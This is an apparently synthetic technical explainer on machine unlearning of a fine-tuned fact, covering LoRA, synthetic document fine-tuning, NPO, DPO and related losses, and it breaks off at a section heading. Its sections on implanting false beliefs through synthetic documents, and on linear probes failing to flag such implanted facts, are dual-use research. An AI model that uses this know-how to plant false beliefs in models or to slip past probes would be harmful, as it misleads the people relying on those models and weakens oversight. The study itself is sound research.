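# Suppressing a fact taught by fine-tuning: contrastive training, its side effects, and whether the knowledge is removed

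## A fact taught by fine-tuning, and what it means to suppress it

Developers can teach a language model a new fact by fine-tuning it on text that states the fact, and they can later train the model to stop stating it. Researchers usually classify this later training as machine unlearning, a field that draws on privacy law and on concern about dangerous knowledge in models. One method is contrastive training, which lowers the probability of the unwanted statement while raising or maintaining the probability of a matched text. The matched text may be a different answer to the same question or a related fact that the model should keep.

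Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on biographies of invented people, and one biography states that Ilse Marrow was born in 1931. This is the target claim, the one taught fact that the model should later stop stating. The fine-tuning also taught neighbouring knowledge, meaning facts close to the target claim that the model should keep: Ilse was a bookbinder, her brother Anton was born in 1934, and Clara Venn, who is unconnected to either of them, was born in 1952. If the model loses the fact that Ilse was a bookbinder, the suppression training has damaged its knowledge of Ilse. If it loses Clara's birth year, the training has damaged its knowledge of birth years in general. Anton's birth year is an intermediate case, because it concerns Ilse's family but is also the same type of fact as Clara's.

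### Next-token probabilities, loss and adapters

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities sum to 1. To generate text, a program chooses a likely token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) works through this loop token by token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

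Training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine these probabilities, so as to reduce a quantity called the loss. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ the standard loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Suppose the text so far is "Ilse Marrow was born in" and the year is a single token. Before fine-tuning, the model spreads its probability over many plausible years and might give 1931 a probability of 0.01, for a loss of about 4.6. After fine-tuning, it might give 1931 a probability of 0.95, for a loss of about 0.05. Fine-tuning uses the same objective as pretraining, the first long phase of training on web text. The difference is the data, which is far smaller and more carefully chosen, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains.

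Many experiments on taught facts use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead of updating all the weights. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains an adapter made of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$. The modified matrix is $W' = W + \gamma BA$, where $\gamma$ is a constant and the rank is the inner dimension shared by $B$ and $A$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the adapter holds about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. Because $W$ does not change, detaching the adapter restores the earlier model, unless someone has merged the adapter into the weights and kept no copy.

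### Question-answer pairs and synthetic documents

The simpler way to teach a fact is to write questions and answers about it. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors, and fine-tuned models on the 4,000 pairs. Since the authors do not exist, a model can only have learned about them from the fine-tuning data. In a first attempt, GPT-4 chose the authors' birth years itself and placed most of them between 1970 and 1980, especially in 1975, so a model could have guessed many of them without learning any. The final version sets birth years, birthplaces and other attributes in advance.

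Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, went further and paired random names with random birth years, so that one person's birth year gives no clue to another's. Their Random Birthdays dataset is the closest published match to the Ilse Marrow case.

*TOFU* also established the terms used in this kind of experiment. The forget set contains the examples that the model is trained away from, which in this benchmark are the questions about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The retain set contains the examples on which its behaviour should stay the same. For comparison, Maini and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model on the retain set alone. Researchers still do this. For example, *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) uses such a "Retrain" model on the same benchmark.

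Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) is more laborious. A developer trains the model on thousands of generated documents that take the fact for granted, much as genuine pretraining text takes the height of Everest for granted. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this recipe:

1. Write a "universe context", several paragraphs that describe a world in which the fact holds, with supporting background and consequences.
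2. Have a language model propose types of document (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), then ideas within each type, then write the documents, and finally criticise and revise them.
3. Put a short marker at the head of each document, leave the marker out of the loss, and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without this step the model tends to bring up the fact in answer to unrelated questions.
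4. Fine-tune a chat model on the mixture with the ordinary next-token loss.

Slocum and colleagues' main runs used 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens in total, alongside 40,000 web pages. Generating the documents cost roughly $80 per fact. Models typically began to answer in line with the fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. A corpus of about 9,600 longer documents, totaling 20.5 million tokens, also works well. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained on 10,000 documents per fact in a single pass. These are large numbers for teaching one sentence about one person, but most SDF research tries to override something the model already knows. For more plausible facts, Slocum and colleagues could use far fewer distinct documents, repeating each one more often, without weakening the result.

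### How firmly a taught fact takes hold

A model that completes "Ilse Marrow was born in" with 1931 may have learned little more than that string. Slocum and colleagues proposed three tests of what they call belief depth. Here "belief" means that the model's behavior and its internal representation of the statement resemble those for facts from pretraining. They taught 24 false facts, one at a time, to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight chat model. The facts ranged from plausible news to absurd physics. They compared SDF with persuasive system prompts and with a method that edits selected weights directly.

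Generality means that the model uses the fact in tasks that don't ask about it. In one test, a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F) had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models taught through SDF or prompting used the taught facts in such tasks, but directly edited models mostly did not. Similarly, a model that has absorbed Ilse Marrow's birth year can work out that she turned eighteen in 1949.

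To test robustness, the researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the taught fact, and had a second model argue against it over four turns. Prompted models often stopped affirming the fact, while SDF models mostly continued to affirm it, except with the most absurd facts. In a separate experiment on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference.

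The test of internal representation used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text) and sort statements into true and false. Probes trained on general knowledge classified most SDF facts as true. A stricter test implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained the probes to pick out the false ones. These probes identified most of the false facts, but they missed every event dated after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five sets of plausible events before it. The events after the cutoff are the closest match for an invented birth year, because nothing in pretraining contradicts them. The model may therefore represent a claim like the one about Ilse Marrow, taught by SDF, much as it represents an ordinary fact, and a developer who wants to suppress the claim can't count on finding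 an internal signal that marks it as false.

Varied training text helps a model use a fact it has been taught. Slocum and colleagues kept the corpus at 40,000 documents and changed only how many different prompts had generated them. More variety greatly improved results on tasks that required the model to use the fact, but had little effect on its answers to direct questions. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, isolated the same effect with much smaller training sets. They taught Qwen3 models invented facts either by repeating one sentence in two formats or by using 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and consequences.

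One of their facts was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10°C. An application question asked how to make solid Zorvathine liquid. A composition question asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, so the model had to combine the taught fact with the temperature of liquid nitrogen. The researchers graded each answer in two ways. Lenient grading accepted any statement of the fact, while strict grading required the right conclusion. When the model was trained on the repeated sentence, its lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than its strict scores, which means it could recite the fact but often could not use it. When it was trained on varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. Training for eight times as many steps on the repeated sentence did not consistently improve performance on the harder questions.

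O'Neill and colleagues then taught one model twenty facts in sequence, merging each adapter into the weights before training the next. At the end, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts when every fact was taught as a repeated sentence, and 46% when every fact was taught through varied examples. Retention of an earlier fact depended mainly on how the later facts were taught. Switching the later facts to varied examples raised retention by 37.6 points, while changing the wording of the earlier fact itself had no clear effect. The size of the updates may partly explain this, since repetition moved the weights further than varied examples did in the same number of steps.

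Teaching facts also damages the model, even before suppression. In the same study, average scores on a small benchmark of mathematics, general knowledge and format-following fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after the model was taught twenty facts with varied examples. Sutradhar and Roger found that SDF on a single fact weakened a model's ability to tell real entities from invented ones, although its scores on three standard capability tests changed by no more than noise. Chat models trained on synthetic documents also sometimes fail to end their answers. Someone who tests only the suppressed model could easily blame suppression for harm caused by the teaching.

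### Why the earlier model is not always an answer

Suppose the developer learns that 1931 is wrong, or that the date is confidential. Real developers face similar demands. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models, point to Article 17 of the European Union's data protection regulation, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. The obvious remedy is to return to the pre-teaching checkpoint, the copy of the model saved before the biographies went in, whose training data never included Ilse Marrow's name.

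Going back to the checkpoint also discards the bookbinding, Anton, Clara Venn and anything else the same training taught. The developer could retrain from the checkpoint with the target claim removed from the data, which takes little compute for a few thousand question-answer pairs. It takes much more if long stages of further training have followed, and it is impossible if the data is lost. The developer also can't simply subtract one early update from a model trained in sequence, as in the twenty-fact experiment. Every later update started from weights that already contained the early one, so subtracting it won't necessarily produce the model that would have existed without it.

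The checkpoint is still useful as a reference because it shows how a model responds without training on the claim. A model with no training data about Ilse Marrow still gives 1931 some probability, as it would any plausible year, so a suppressed model that gives 1931 far less is also abnormal. The comparison is limited because the checkpoint was not trained on facts about her brother Anton either. A model trained on the fact that Anton was born in 1934 may reasonably favour years near 1934 for his sister. For that question, a model trained on everything except the target claim is a fairer comparison, if a developer has the resources to train one.

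### Suppression, removal and contrastive training

Suppressing a claim means that the model no longer states it in the contexts tested, even if the weights still carry information about it. Removing a claim means that the weights no longer carry that information, a condition that Deeb and Roger define formally. Researchers often call both "unlearning".

A model can fail to state a fact it still retains, even when nobody is trying to hide that fact. O'Neill and colleagues found 54 cases in which the model had been taught a fact by repetition but failed every question about it once twenty facts had been taught. They then checked the probability of a plain statement of each lost fact. In the median case, 69% of the original increase in its log-probability remained. Most of the wrong answers contained material from facts taught later, so the newer facts may have interfered with the older ones.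 The evidence is indirect, since it rests on one statement per fact and the researchers did not show that anyone could recover the lost answers. Still, it is enough to make failed answers a poor proof that the model has lost the fact.

Contrastive training is a family of methods, so the name alone does not establish whether a fact has been removed or only suppressed. These methods all make one text less likely while making another more likely or keeping its likelihood steady. They differ in which text is raised or held steady, which loss compares the two, and which tokens count towards that loss. One version reverses the usual loss on the forget set and adds the ordinary loss on the retain set. Another replaces the second term with a penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of the model on retain examples. Ren and colleagues class both among the methods intended to remove knowledge, and training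 on deliberately wrong answers among those intended only to suppress it. They also review evidence that many of the methods intended for removal may only suppress knowledge in practice.

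## Building contrastive pairs and choosing the loss

A contrastive pair consists of a prompt, a rejected answer that states the target claim, and a preferred answer to replace it. For Ilse Marrow, the prompt might be "When was Ilse Marrow born?", the rejected answer "Ilse Marrow was born in 1931", and the preferred answer the same sentence with a different year. If the two answers differ only in the year, training can't lower the loss just by changing the length or style of the model's replies. The developer can copy the rejected answer from the fine-tuning data or use the taught model's own answer to the prompt. Using the model's own answer targets the wording it actually produces.

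Developers can also build reversed pairs for facts the model should keep. For an unlearning competition, Sabzevari, Molazadeh and colleagues paired each true answer in the retain set with a generated wrong one and marked the true answer as preferred (*NLPART at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, 2025). For Ilse's brother Anton, the preferred answer would be 1934 and the rejected answer some other year.

### Choosing the preferred answer

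The target claim determines the rejected answer, but the developer has to choose the preferred one. The simplest choice is "I don't know". It fits every prompt and is honest for a model that is supposed not to know the fact. But the model tends to learn the reply without learning when to use it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that models trained this way also gave the reply to common-sense questions. A refusal, such as "I cannot provide information on that", carries the same risk and also suggests to the person asking that there is something to find.

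Another choice is an invented alternative, such as 1947. Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024) compared the two choices on TOFU's fictitious authors in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*. In their method, AltPO, they showed the taught model each question with its original answer and asked for a plausible answer with the facts changed. They sampled five alternatives per question and trained on them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a loss explained below. They argue against "I don't know" on the grounds that it is far from anything the model would otherwise say to such a question, so training has to change the weights more to produce it.

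The main measure was forget quality, the p-value of a test for a difference between the suppressed model and one never trained on the forgotten authors. The test compares the probabilities each model gives to correct answers relative to wrong ones. A value above 0.05 counts as a pass, but it means only that the test detected no clear difference. When the model had to forget 20 of the 200 authors, AltPO scored 0.74 and "I don't know" 0.37. A second language model judged 86% of AltPO's answers about the forgotten authors to be sensible and consistent with the question, compared with 65% for "I don't know".

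With a single invented year, the model may learn 1947 as firmly as it had learned 1931. AltPO's forget quality rose from 0.06 with one alternative per question to 0.10 with two and 0.74 with five, then fell to 0.25 with ten. The best number of alternatives is therefore uncertain, but using several does reduce the model's confidence in any one of them. The probability it assigned to its own answers fell steadily, from 0.87 with one alternative to 0.65 with ten.

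The pre-teaching checkpoint is a more principled source of alternatives because its answers can't leak the claim, and sampling from it many times gives a realistic spread of years. Mekala and colleagues tried something similar by having a base Llama 2 model, which had not been trained on facts about the authors, write the alternatives. Forget quality was about the same (0.71 against 0.74 in the same comparison), and the share of sensible answers rose from 88% to 94%.

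Sampling from the checkpoint doesn't guarantee that the trained model will match it. If the checkpoint gives 1931 a probability of 0.01, about one sample in a hundred will be 1931. The preferred and rejected answers in that pair are then identical, so it contributes nothing to a DPO loss. All the other pairs lower the probability of 1931, so training can easily take it below 0.01.

### What invented alternatives cost

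Training on invented answers teaches a model to state falsehoods. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the consequences in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*. They used seven methods, all with LoRA adapters, to suppress knowledge about 200 real public figures from the RWKU benchmark in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each method, they calculated a retain cost, which is the drop in accuracy on knowledge the model should keep divided by the drop on knowledge it should lose. They also measured the change in how often the model avoided hallucination on HaluEval, a benchmark of general questions.

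| Method | Retain cost, Llama | Retain cost, Mistral | Change in non-hallucination rate, Llama | Change in non-hallucination rate, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.28 | 0.45 | −5.1 points | −4.7 points |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.33 | 0.51 | −4.6 | −2.4 |
| Ordinary training on refusals | 0.44 | 0.50 | +14.3 | −5.5 |
| DPO, refusals preferred | 0.54 | 0.58 | +21.0 | −10.4 |
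| DPO, invented passages preferred | 0.92 | 0.91 | −25.9 | −48.4 |
| Ordinary training on invented passages | 1.30 | 1.60 | −32.6 | −11.3 |
| AltPO | 0.61 | 0.71 | −25.4 | −25.3 |

Ordinary training on invented passages did the most damage to the knowledge to be kept. On Llama, it lowered accuracy on the targets from 92.3% to 62.4%, but accuracy on the knowledge to be kept fell further, from 92.1% to 53.2%. AltPO damaged that knowledge only slightly more than DPO with refusals did, but it did much worse on hallucination, losing about 25 points on both models. The hallucination gains for refusals on Llama are probably misleading, because a model that refuses too often can score well on HaluEval.

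Ye and colleagues trace part of the harm to contradictions in the training data. If one invented passage has Stephen King born in Beijing and another has him born in London, training on them moves the weights in different directions. The researchers computed each passage's gradient (the direction in which it would move the weights) and compared the gradients in pairs. Fewer than 10% of pairs of true passages had opposing gradients, versus nearly half of pairs of invented ones.

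They then built a consistent set by extracting each person's attributes and having a language model change them together, so that a new birthplace matched a new country. They generated 500 passages and discarded any that contradicted the new profile. Opposing gradients almost vanished. Accuracy on the targets fell to 37.6%, compared with 48.8% after training on the contradictory passages, while accuracy on retained knowledge was almost unchanged at about 57%. A mixture with 10% contradictory passages showed no such improvement in forgetting. Consistency therefore produced more forgetting with about the same damage to retained knowledge. The researchers did not report HaluEval results for the consistent set.

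These findings seem to conflict with AltPO's, where several incompatible answers worked better than one. The difference probably comes from the kind of fact being suppressed. For an isolated birth year, several incompatible answers spread the probability over many years, as the checkpoint does. The facts in a biography depend on one another, so contradictions there may disturb much more than the target. The side effects in the table may also overstate the risk for Ilse Marrow, since Ye and colleagues suppressed many facts about each famous person, all learned in pretraining. No comparable measurement exists for one recently taught date. Anyone who uses invented answers should at least test whether the model has begun to invent answers elsewhere.

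### Losses that push the target down

The next choice is the loss. Let $p$ be the probability that the model in training gives to the rejected answer, and $p_0$ the probability given to it by a frozen reference model. The reference is normally the taught model as it was just before suppression, not the pre-teaching checkpoint. Let $r = p/p_0$, so that $r$ starts at 1 and falls as training proceeds. Three losses use only the rejected answer:

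$$L_{\text{ascent}} = \log p$$

$$L_{\text{unlikelihood}} = -\log(1-p)$$

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the ordinary loss, so the loss falls as the answer becomes less likely. Unlikelihood training, originally developed to reduce repetitive text, lowers the loss when the model moves probability from the rejected answer to anything else. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), introduced by Zhang and colleagues, lowers the answer's probability relative to the reference model. The positive constant $\beta$ controls how soon the gradient weakens as that probability falls.

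All three move the weights in the same direction, the one that lowers $\log p$. They differ in the size of the step. Differentiating each loss gives $\nabla L = w\,\nabla \log p$, where the weight $w$ is 1 for gradient ascent, $p/(1-p)$ for unlikelihood and $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$ for NPO. If the taught model gives 1931 a probability of 0.95, the weights develop as follows:

| Probability of 1931 | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 1 | Unlikelihood |
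|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (start) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 19 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 9 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 0.0095 (r = 0.01) | 1 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

Unlikelihood's large weights at the start are offset by $\nabla \log p$, which is small when $p$ is close to 1. A model computes a raw score for every token and then converts the scores into probabilities. For a one-token answer, $\log p$ changes with the answer's score at a rate of $1-p$. Multiplying this rate by a loss's weight gives the strength with which that loss pushes down the score of 1931. For unlikelihood the result is $p$, which is 0.9 when the probability is 0.9 and 0.01 when it is 0.01. For gradient ascent it is $1-p$, which is 0.1 and 0.99 at those same probabilities. Gradient ascent therefore pushes hardest after the model has stopped giving the answer.

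Gradient ascent can wreck a model because its loss has no lower bound. Ideally, training would stop when the probability of 1931 is near the checkpoint's 0.01. But reducing it from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the loss by 4.6, and reducing it to 0.000001 lowers the loss by another 4.6. The weights that produce 1931 also help the model produce Anton's and Clara's birth years and the grammar of the sentence around them, so each step past that point changes these shared weights without any benefit.

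Zhang and colleagues observed this collapse on TOFU. When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, forget quality under gradient ascent peaked at the sixth training step and then fell sharply. Models trained further produced gibberish. Zhang and colleagues also proved that in logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model, gradient ascent moves the parameters away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. The proof requires certain conditions on the data. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

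The table shows that the weight drops much sooner with a larger $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, it has dropped to 0.1 when the probability of 1931 is 0.05, still above the checkpoint's level. With $\beta = 0.1$, it doesn't drop that far until $r$ is around $10^{-13}$. Neither setting makes training stop at 0.01, so the developer has to track the probability and compare it with the checkpoint's.

Zhang and colleagues point out that AdamW, the usual algorithm for turning gradients into weight updates, is insensitive to the overall scale of the loss. A shrinking NPO weight therefore gives most protection when the batch also contains examples whose gradients stay large. If the batch contains only one target claim, AdamW can partly cancel the slowdown.

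Gradient difference adds those other examples. It combines ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set:

$$L_{\text{difference}} = \log p(y_f \mid x_f) - \lambda \log p(y_r \mid x_r)$$

Here $x_f$ and $y_f$ are a prompt and answer from the forget set, $x_r$ and $y_r$ come from the retain set, and $\lambda$ weights the second term. If Clara's birth year is in the retain set and its probability drops from 0.95 to 0.5, her term in the loss rises from 0.05 to 0.69 and training pushes the probability back up. The second term can't fall below zero, but the first has no lower limit, so ascent continues even when the retained answers are nearly perfect. The retain set also doesn't directly train the model on what to say about Ilse.

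In Mekala and colleagues' experiments, the model kept its general utility after gradient difference on 20 authors (0.64, compared with 0.62 before suppression), but their judge found only 1% of its answers about the forgotten authors sensible. NPO slows this degradation but doesn't specify what the model should answer instead. With the same kind of retain term, NPO passed the forget-quality test with 0.68, but only 20% of the model's answers were sensible.

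### DPO and the gap between two answers

DPO does specify one. Researchers developed it to train chat models on human preferences between two replies. For suppression, the rejected reply is the target claim. Let $r_f$ be the probability ratio for the rejected answer, as before, and $r_a$ the same ratio for the preferred answer. In the scaling that Mekala and colleagues use, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\left(\beta \log r_a - \beta \log r_f\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

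In words, the loss falls when the preferred answer gains on the rejected one, compared with where both stood in the reference model. Its gradient raises $\log p$ for the preferred answer and lowers it for the rejected answer, with the same weight on each:

$$w = \frac{2r_f^{\beta}}{r_f^{\beta} + r_a^{\beta}}$$

Setting $r_a$ to 1 gives the NPO weight, so NPO is DPO with the preferred answer left out.

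DPO is contrastive in the strict sense because its loss compares two answers to the same prompt, and the update for each answer depends on both. Gradient ascent, unlikelihood and NPO are not contrastive on their own because they use a single answer. Gradient difference and NPO with a retain term are contrastive in a looser sense. They lower the probability of one text and raise that of another, but the texts answer different prompts and the loss adds a separate term for each. All these losses act on output probabilities, while other methods act on the model's internal activations.

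The alternative answer and the rejected answer both matter in the DPO comparison. When Mekala and colleagues trained only on the alternative answers with the ordinary loss, forget quality was about $10^{-15}$, far below the pass mark. A DPO-style loss without the rejected answer did little better. Keeping both answers but replacing DPO with a plain difference of log-probabilities gave a forget quality of 0.14, and only 49% of answers were sensible. That version applies gradient ascent to the rejected answer with a weight that never shrinks.

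However, DPO's loss can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely, because it depends only on the gap between two log-ratios. Suppose the taught model gives 1931 a probability of 0.95 and the preferred answer, 1947, a probability of 0.01. After training, 1931 has 0.001 and 1947 has 0.004. The log-ratio of 1931 is now −6.9 and that of 1947 is −0.9, so the gap has widened from 0 to about 6 and the loss has fallen. But both years have become less likely, and 99.5% of the probability is now on answers outside the pair. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) makes the general point that training can minimise the loss by driving the rejected answer's probability towards zero, whatever happens to the preferred one.

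The effect also occurs in practice. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-likelihood of both chosen and rejected answers fell on held-out data after DPO. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called the effect likelihood displacement and reproduced it with a single prompt and one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and the probability of "Yes" rose.

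They explain this using the vectors that a model uses to score tokens. Each token's score is the inner product of its vector with the model's hidden state, a list of numbers summarising the text so far. A DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction $u_a - u_f$, the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose the two tokens are similar, with $u_f = (1, 0)$ and $u_a = (1, 0.3)$. Their difference is $(0, 0.3)$. Moving the hidden state by this difference raises the preferred token's score by 0.09, but it raises the score of an unrelated token with the vector $(0, 1)$ by 0.3. If the unrelated token gains enough probability, the preferred token's probability falls even though its score rose.

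A pair that differs only in a birth year may well be of this kind, since the vectors for two years are likely to be similar. Matching the pair closely helps isolate the fact, but it therefore also increases the risk of displacement. *Stable Preference Optimization*, a 2025 analysis of DPO, shows that the lost probability can move to whichever other answer was already likely. For Ilse Marrow, that might be a neighbouring year, which would do little harm, or the same fact in another form, such as "the early thirties", which would mean the fact had not been suppressed.

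The risk also depends on the training set. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one step on an isolated pair raised the preferred answer and lowered the rejected one. It also raised other answers similar in meaning to the preferred one, which can cause interference in a larger dataset. Razin and colleagues' numbers don't apply directly to suppression, because most of their preferred answers started out very likely, while an invented year starts at a probability near 0.01 and has room to rise. It is practical to record the probability of each answer separately, since displacement can't be detected from the DPO loss alone. Adding the ordinary loss on the preferred answer also helps, although in Razin and colleagues' experiments on refusal training, removing pairs whose two answers had very similar internal representations worked better.

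### Results on taught facts

The largest comparison of these losses on taught facts is a competition, *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025). The organisers fine-tuned OLMo models with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters to memorise invented stories, invented biographies and real Wikipedia biographies. The invented biographies included randomly chosen birthdays, so they closely resemble the Ilse Marrow case. Teams submitted code, which the organisers ran on forget and retain sets that the teams had not seen.

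The final score averaged three numbers between 0 and 1. The first combined twelve measures of forgetting and retention. The second came from an attack that uses the model's loss to guess whether a text was in its training data. This number was highest when the guesses were no better than chance, and it fell if the model gave the forgotten texts a suspiciously low probability. The third was accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

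Sabzevari and colleagues used DPO in their entry. In one run, they had another model, Phi-4, generate several candidates for each preferred answer and chose the one that shared the least wording with the original answer. In a second run, they used variants of "I do not know" as the preferred answers. Both runs scored 0.0 for forgetting and 0.0 on the attack, as did ordinary training on the same preferred answers. The better DPO run had a final score of 0.165, slightly below the model's score of 0.170 before any suppression.

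This is weak evidence against DPO itself. The forgetting score is a harmonic mean, so a single measure at zero brings the whole score to zero. The team also trained for only three epochs (passes through the data), with the first four layers frozen. Mekala and colleagues, who succeeded with DPO, used five prompt-specific alternatives, a separate retain loss and a search over settings. Still, the team's main measures barely changed, so matched pairs and a DPO loss don't guarantee suppression.

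Bronec and Helcl (2025), in *Atyaephyra at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, combined NPO with LoRA. NPO needs the reference model's probabilities, which usually means keeping a second copy of the model in memory. With LoRA, one copy is enough because switching the adapter off restores the reference model. Bronec and Helcl set $\beta$ to 0.5 and the LoRA rank to 5, and added the ordinary loss on the retain set. In some runs they also penalized changes in the model's predictions on that set.

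In the team's own tests on the 7B model, NPO with the retain loss alone reached a final score of 0.516 after 10 epochs, compared with 0.188 for the organisers' NPO baseline and 0.243 for gradient difference. After 20 epochs, its score had dropped to 0.429. The forgetting score had barely changed, but the attack score had fallen from 0.657 to 0.389. NPO had slowed down but had not stopped in time to prevent this. Adding the penalty delayed forgetting but raised the final score at 20 epochs to about 0.49 to 0.51. In the competition, a programming error cut the team's 7B run to three epochs, and it placed poorly. With the error fixed, the method came third on the 1B model.

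AILS-NTUA, the winning team on both models, used gradient difference, the loss with the least protection against collapse. The team trained LoRA adapters and mixed small portions of the forget set with a large, resampled retain set. Its 7B model scored 0.827 for forgetting and 0.847 on the attack. The second-placed team scored higher for forgetting (0.944) but only 0.048 on the attack. A good forgetting score can easily mislead. *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) reports a forgetting score of 0.964 on the 7B model but a 46% fall in MMLU accuracy, and the organisers excluded the result from the main ranking. How a team mixed its data and decided when to stop training apparently mattered at least as much as its choice of loss.

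A more recent method, *LUNE* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), has no loss term that directly lowers the probability of the original answer. It trains LoRA adapters on "negative examples", such as "The capital of France is not Paris" or "The capital of France is Lyon". The paper describes the training as lowering the probability of these examples, but its loss is the ordinary $-\log p(y^- \mid x)$, where $y^-$ is the negative example, so minimising it makes them more likely. The original answer loses probability only because the replacements gain it. *LUNE* therefore trains on replacement answers and is not contrastive in the strict sense.

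On TOFU, training with LUNE suppressed the original answer to 89.0% of questions, compared with 84.7% for NPO and 69.5% for gradient ascent. On paraphrased questions, LUNE's figure was 80.8%. The type of replacement also mattered. On RWKU, explicit alternatives such as Lyon suppressed 88.5% of the answers, hedged statements such as "Paris may not always be considered France's capital" 78.0%, and loosely related remarks about France 65.3%. A developer should therefore replace 1931 with a specific year rather than a vague date. A denial such as "Ilse Marrow was not born in 1931" is also a poor choice, because it still contains the date, so training on it makes the model more likely to write 1931 after her name.

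LUNE succeeded, but Mekala and colleagues found that training on alternatives alone fails badly. The results probably differ because the studies measured forgetting differently. LUNE's success rate counts answers that don't contain the original fact, while forget quality also depends on how much probability the model still assigns to that fact. A model can answer 1947 every time and still rank 1931 second, far above any other year. LUNE also kept 93.7% of the model's general performance on RWKU, the benchmark on which Ye and colleagues recorded heavy damage from a similar method. But Liu and colleagues measured this on a general-purpose validation set, so it is weak evidence about the effect on facts close to the target.

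Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, combined NPO with the ordinary loss. They applied NPO to software package names that a model had made up and the ordinary loss to real ones, which reduced made-up names by 88%. They also note that NPO's frozen reference becomes outdated over many epochs. Their targets were the model's own errors, not taught facts, but the same combination would suit a taught birth year, with NPO on 1931 and the ordinary loss on years sampled from the checkpoint. The ordinary loss directly raises the probability of the sampled years, which avoids the case in which DPO widens the gap between two answers while both become less likely.

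For one taught fact, the choice of loss depends largely on whether the developer has the checkpoint from before the teaching. If so, DPO or the combined loss can use the checkpoint's answers as replacements, and the developer can stop training when the probability of 1931 reaches the checkpoint's level. If not, NPO with a retain term avoids teaching a new falsehood but gives less control over what the model says about Ilse. Gradient difference is the simplest to run and can win a competition, but the developer needs to monitor it closely and stop early. In Ye and colleagues' experiments on consumer graphics cards, suppressing one person took about 8 minutes with gradient ascent, 15 with NPO, 11 with AltPO and 30 to 37 with the two other DPO variants.

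## Choosing which tokens carry the loss, and handling padding

A model's loss on a text is a sum with one term per token, so a developer can include only chosen tokens, which is called token filtering. This matters in suppression because most words in a sentence that states a fact have little to do with the fact.

Suppose a model has been taught the answer "Ilse Marrow was born in 1931", and at the relevant positions it gives "1931" a probability of 0.95 and "was" a probability of 0.98. Under gradient ascent, lowering the probability of "1931" to 0.01 reduces the loss by 4.55. Lowering the probability of "was" to 0.01 reduces the loss by 4.58 but doesn't suppress the date. If every word is one token, five of the six terms in the loss penalise Ilse's name and ordinary grammar.

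NPO has a less obvious version of the problem. Its weight depends on the probability ratio for the whole answer, which is the product of the token ratios. If training makes the model a hundred times less likely to begin with "Ilse", the whole ratio drops to 0.01, even if 1931 still follows "Ilse Marrow was born in" with a probability of 0.95. With $\beta = 1$, the weight is then 0.02 and training almost stops. The model now rarely starts the sentence itself, but it usually gives the date if someone types the start. Experiments have found this kind of suppression, which affects answer templates more than keywords.

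### What cancels in a matched pair

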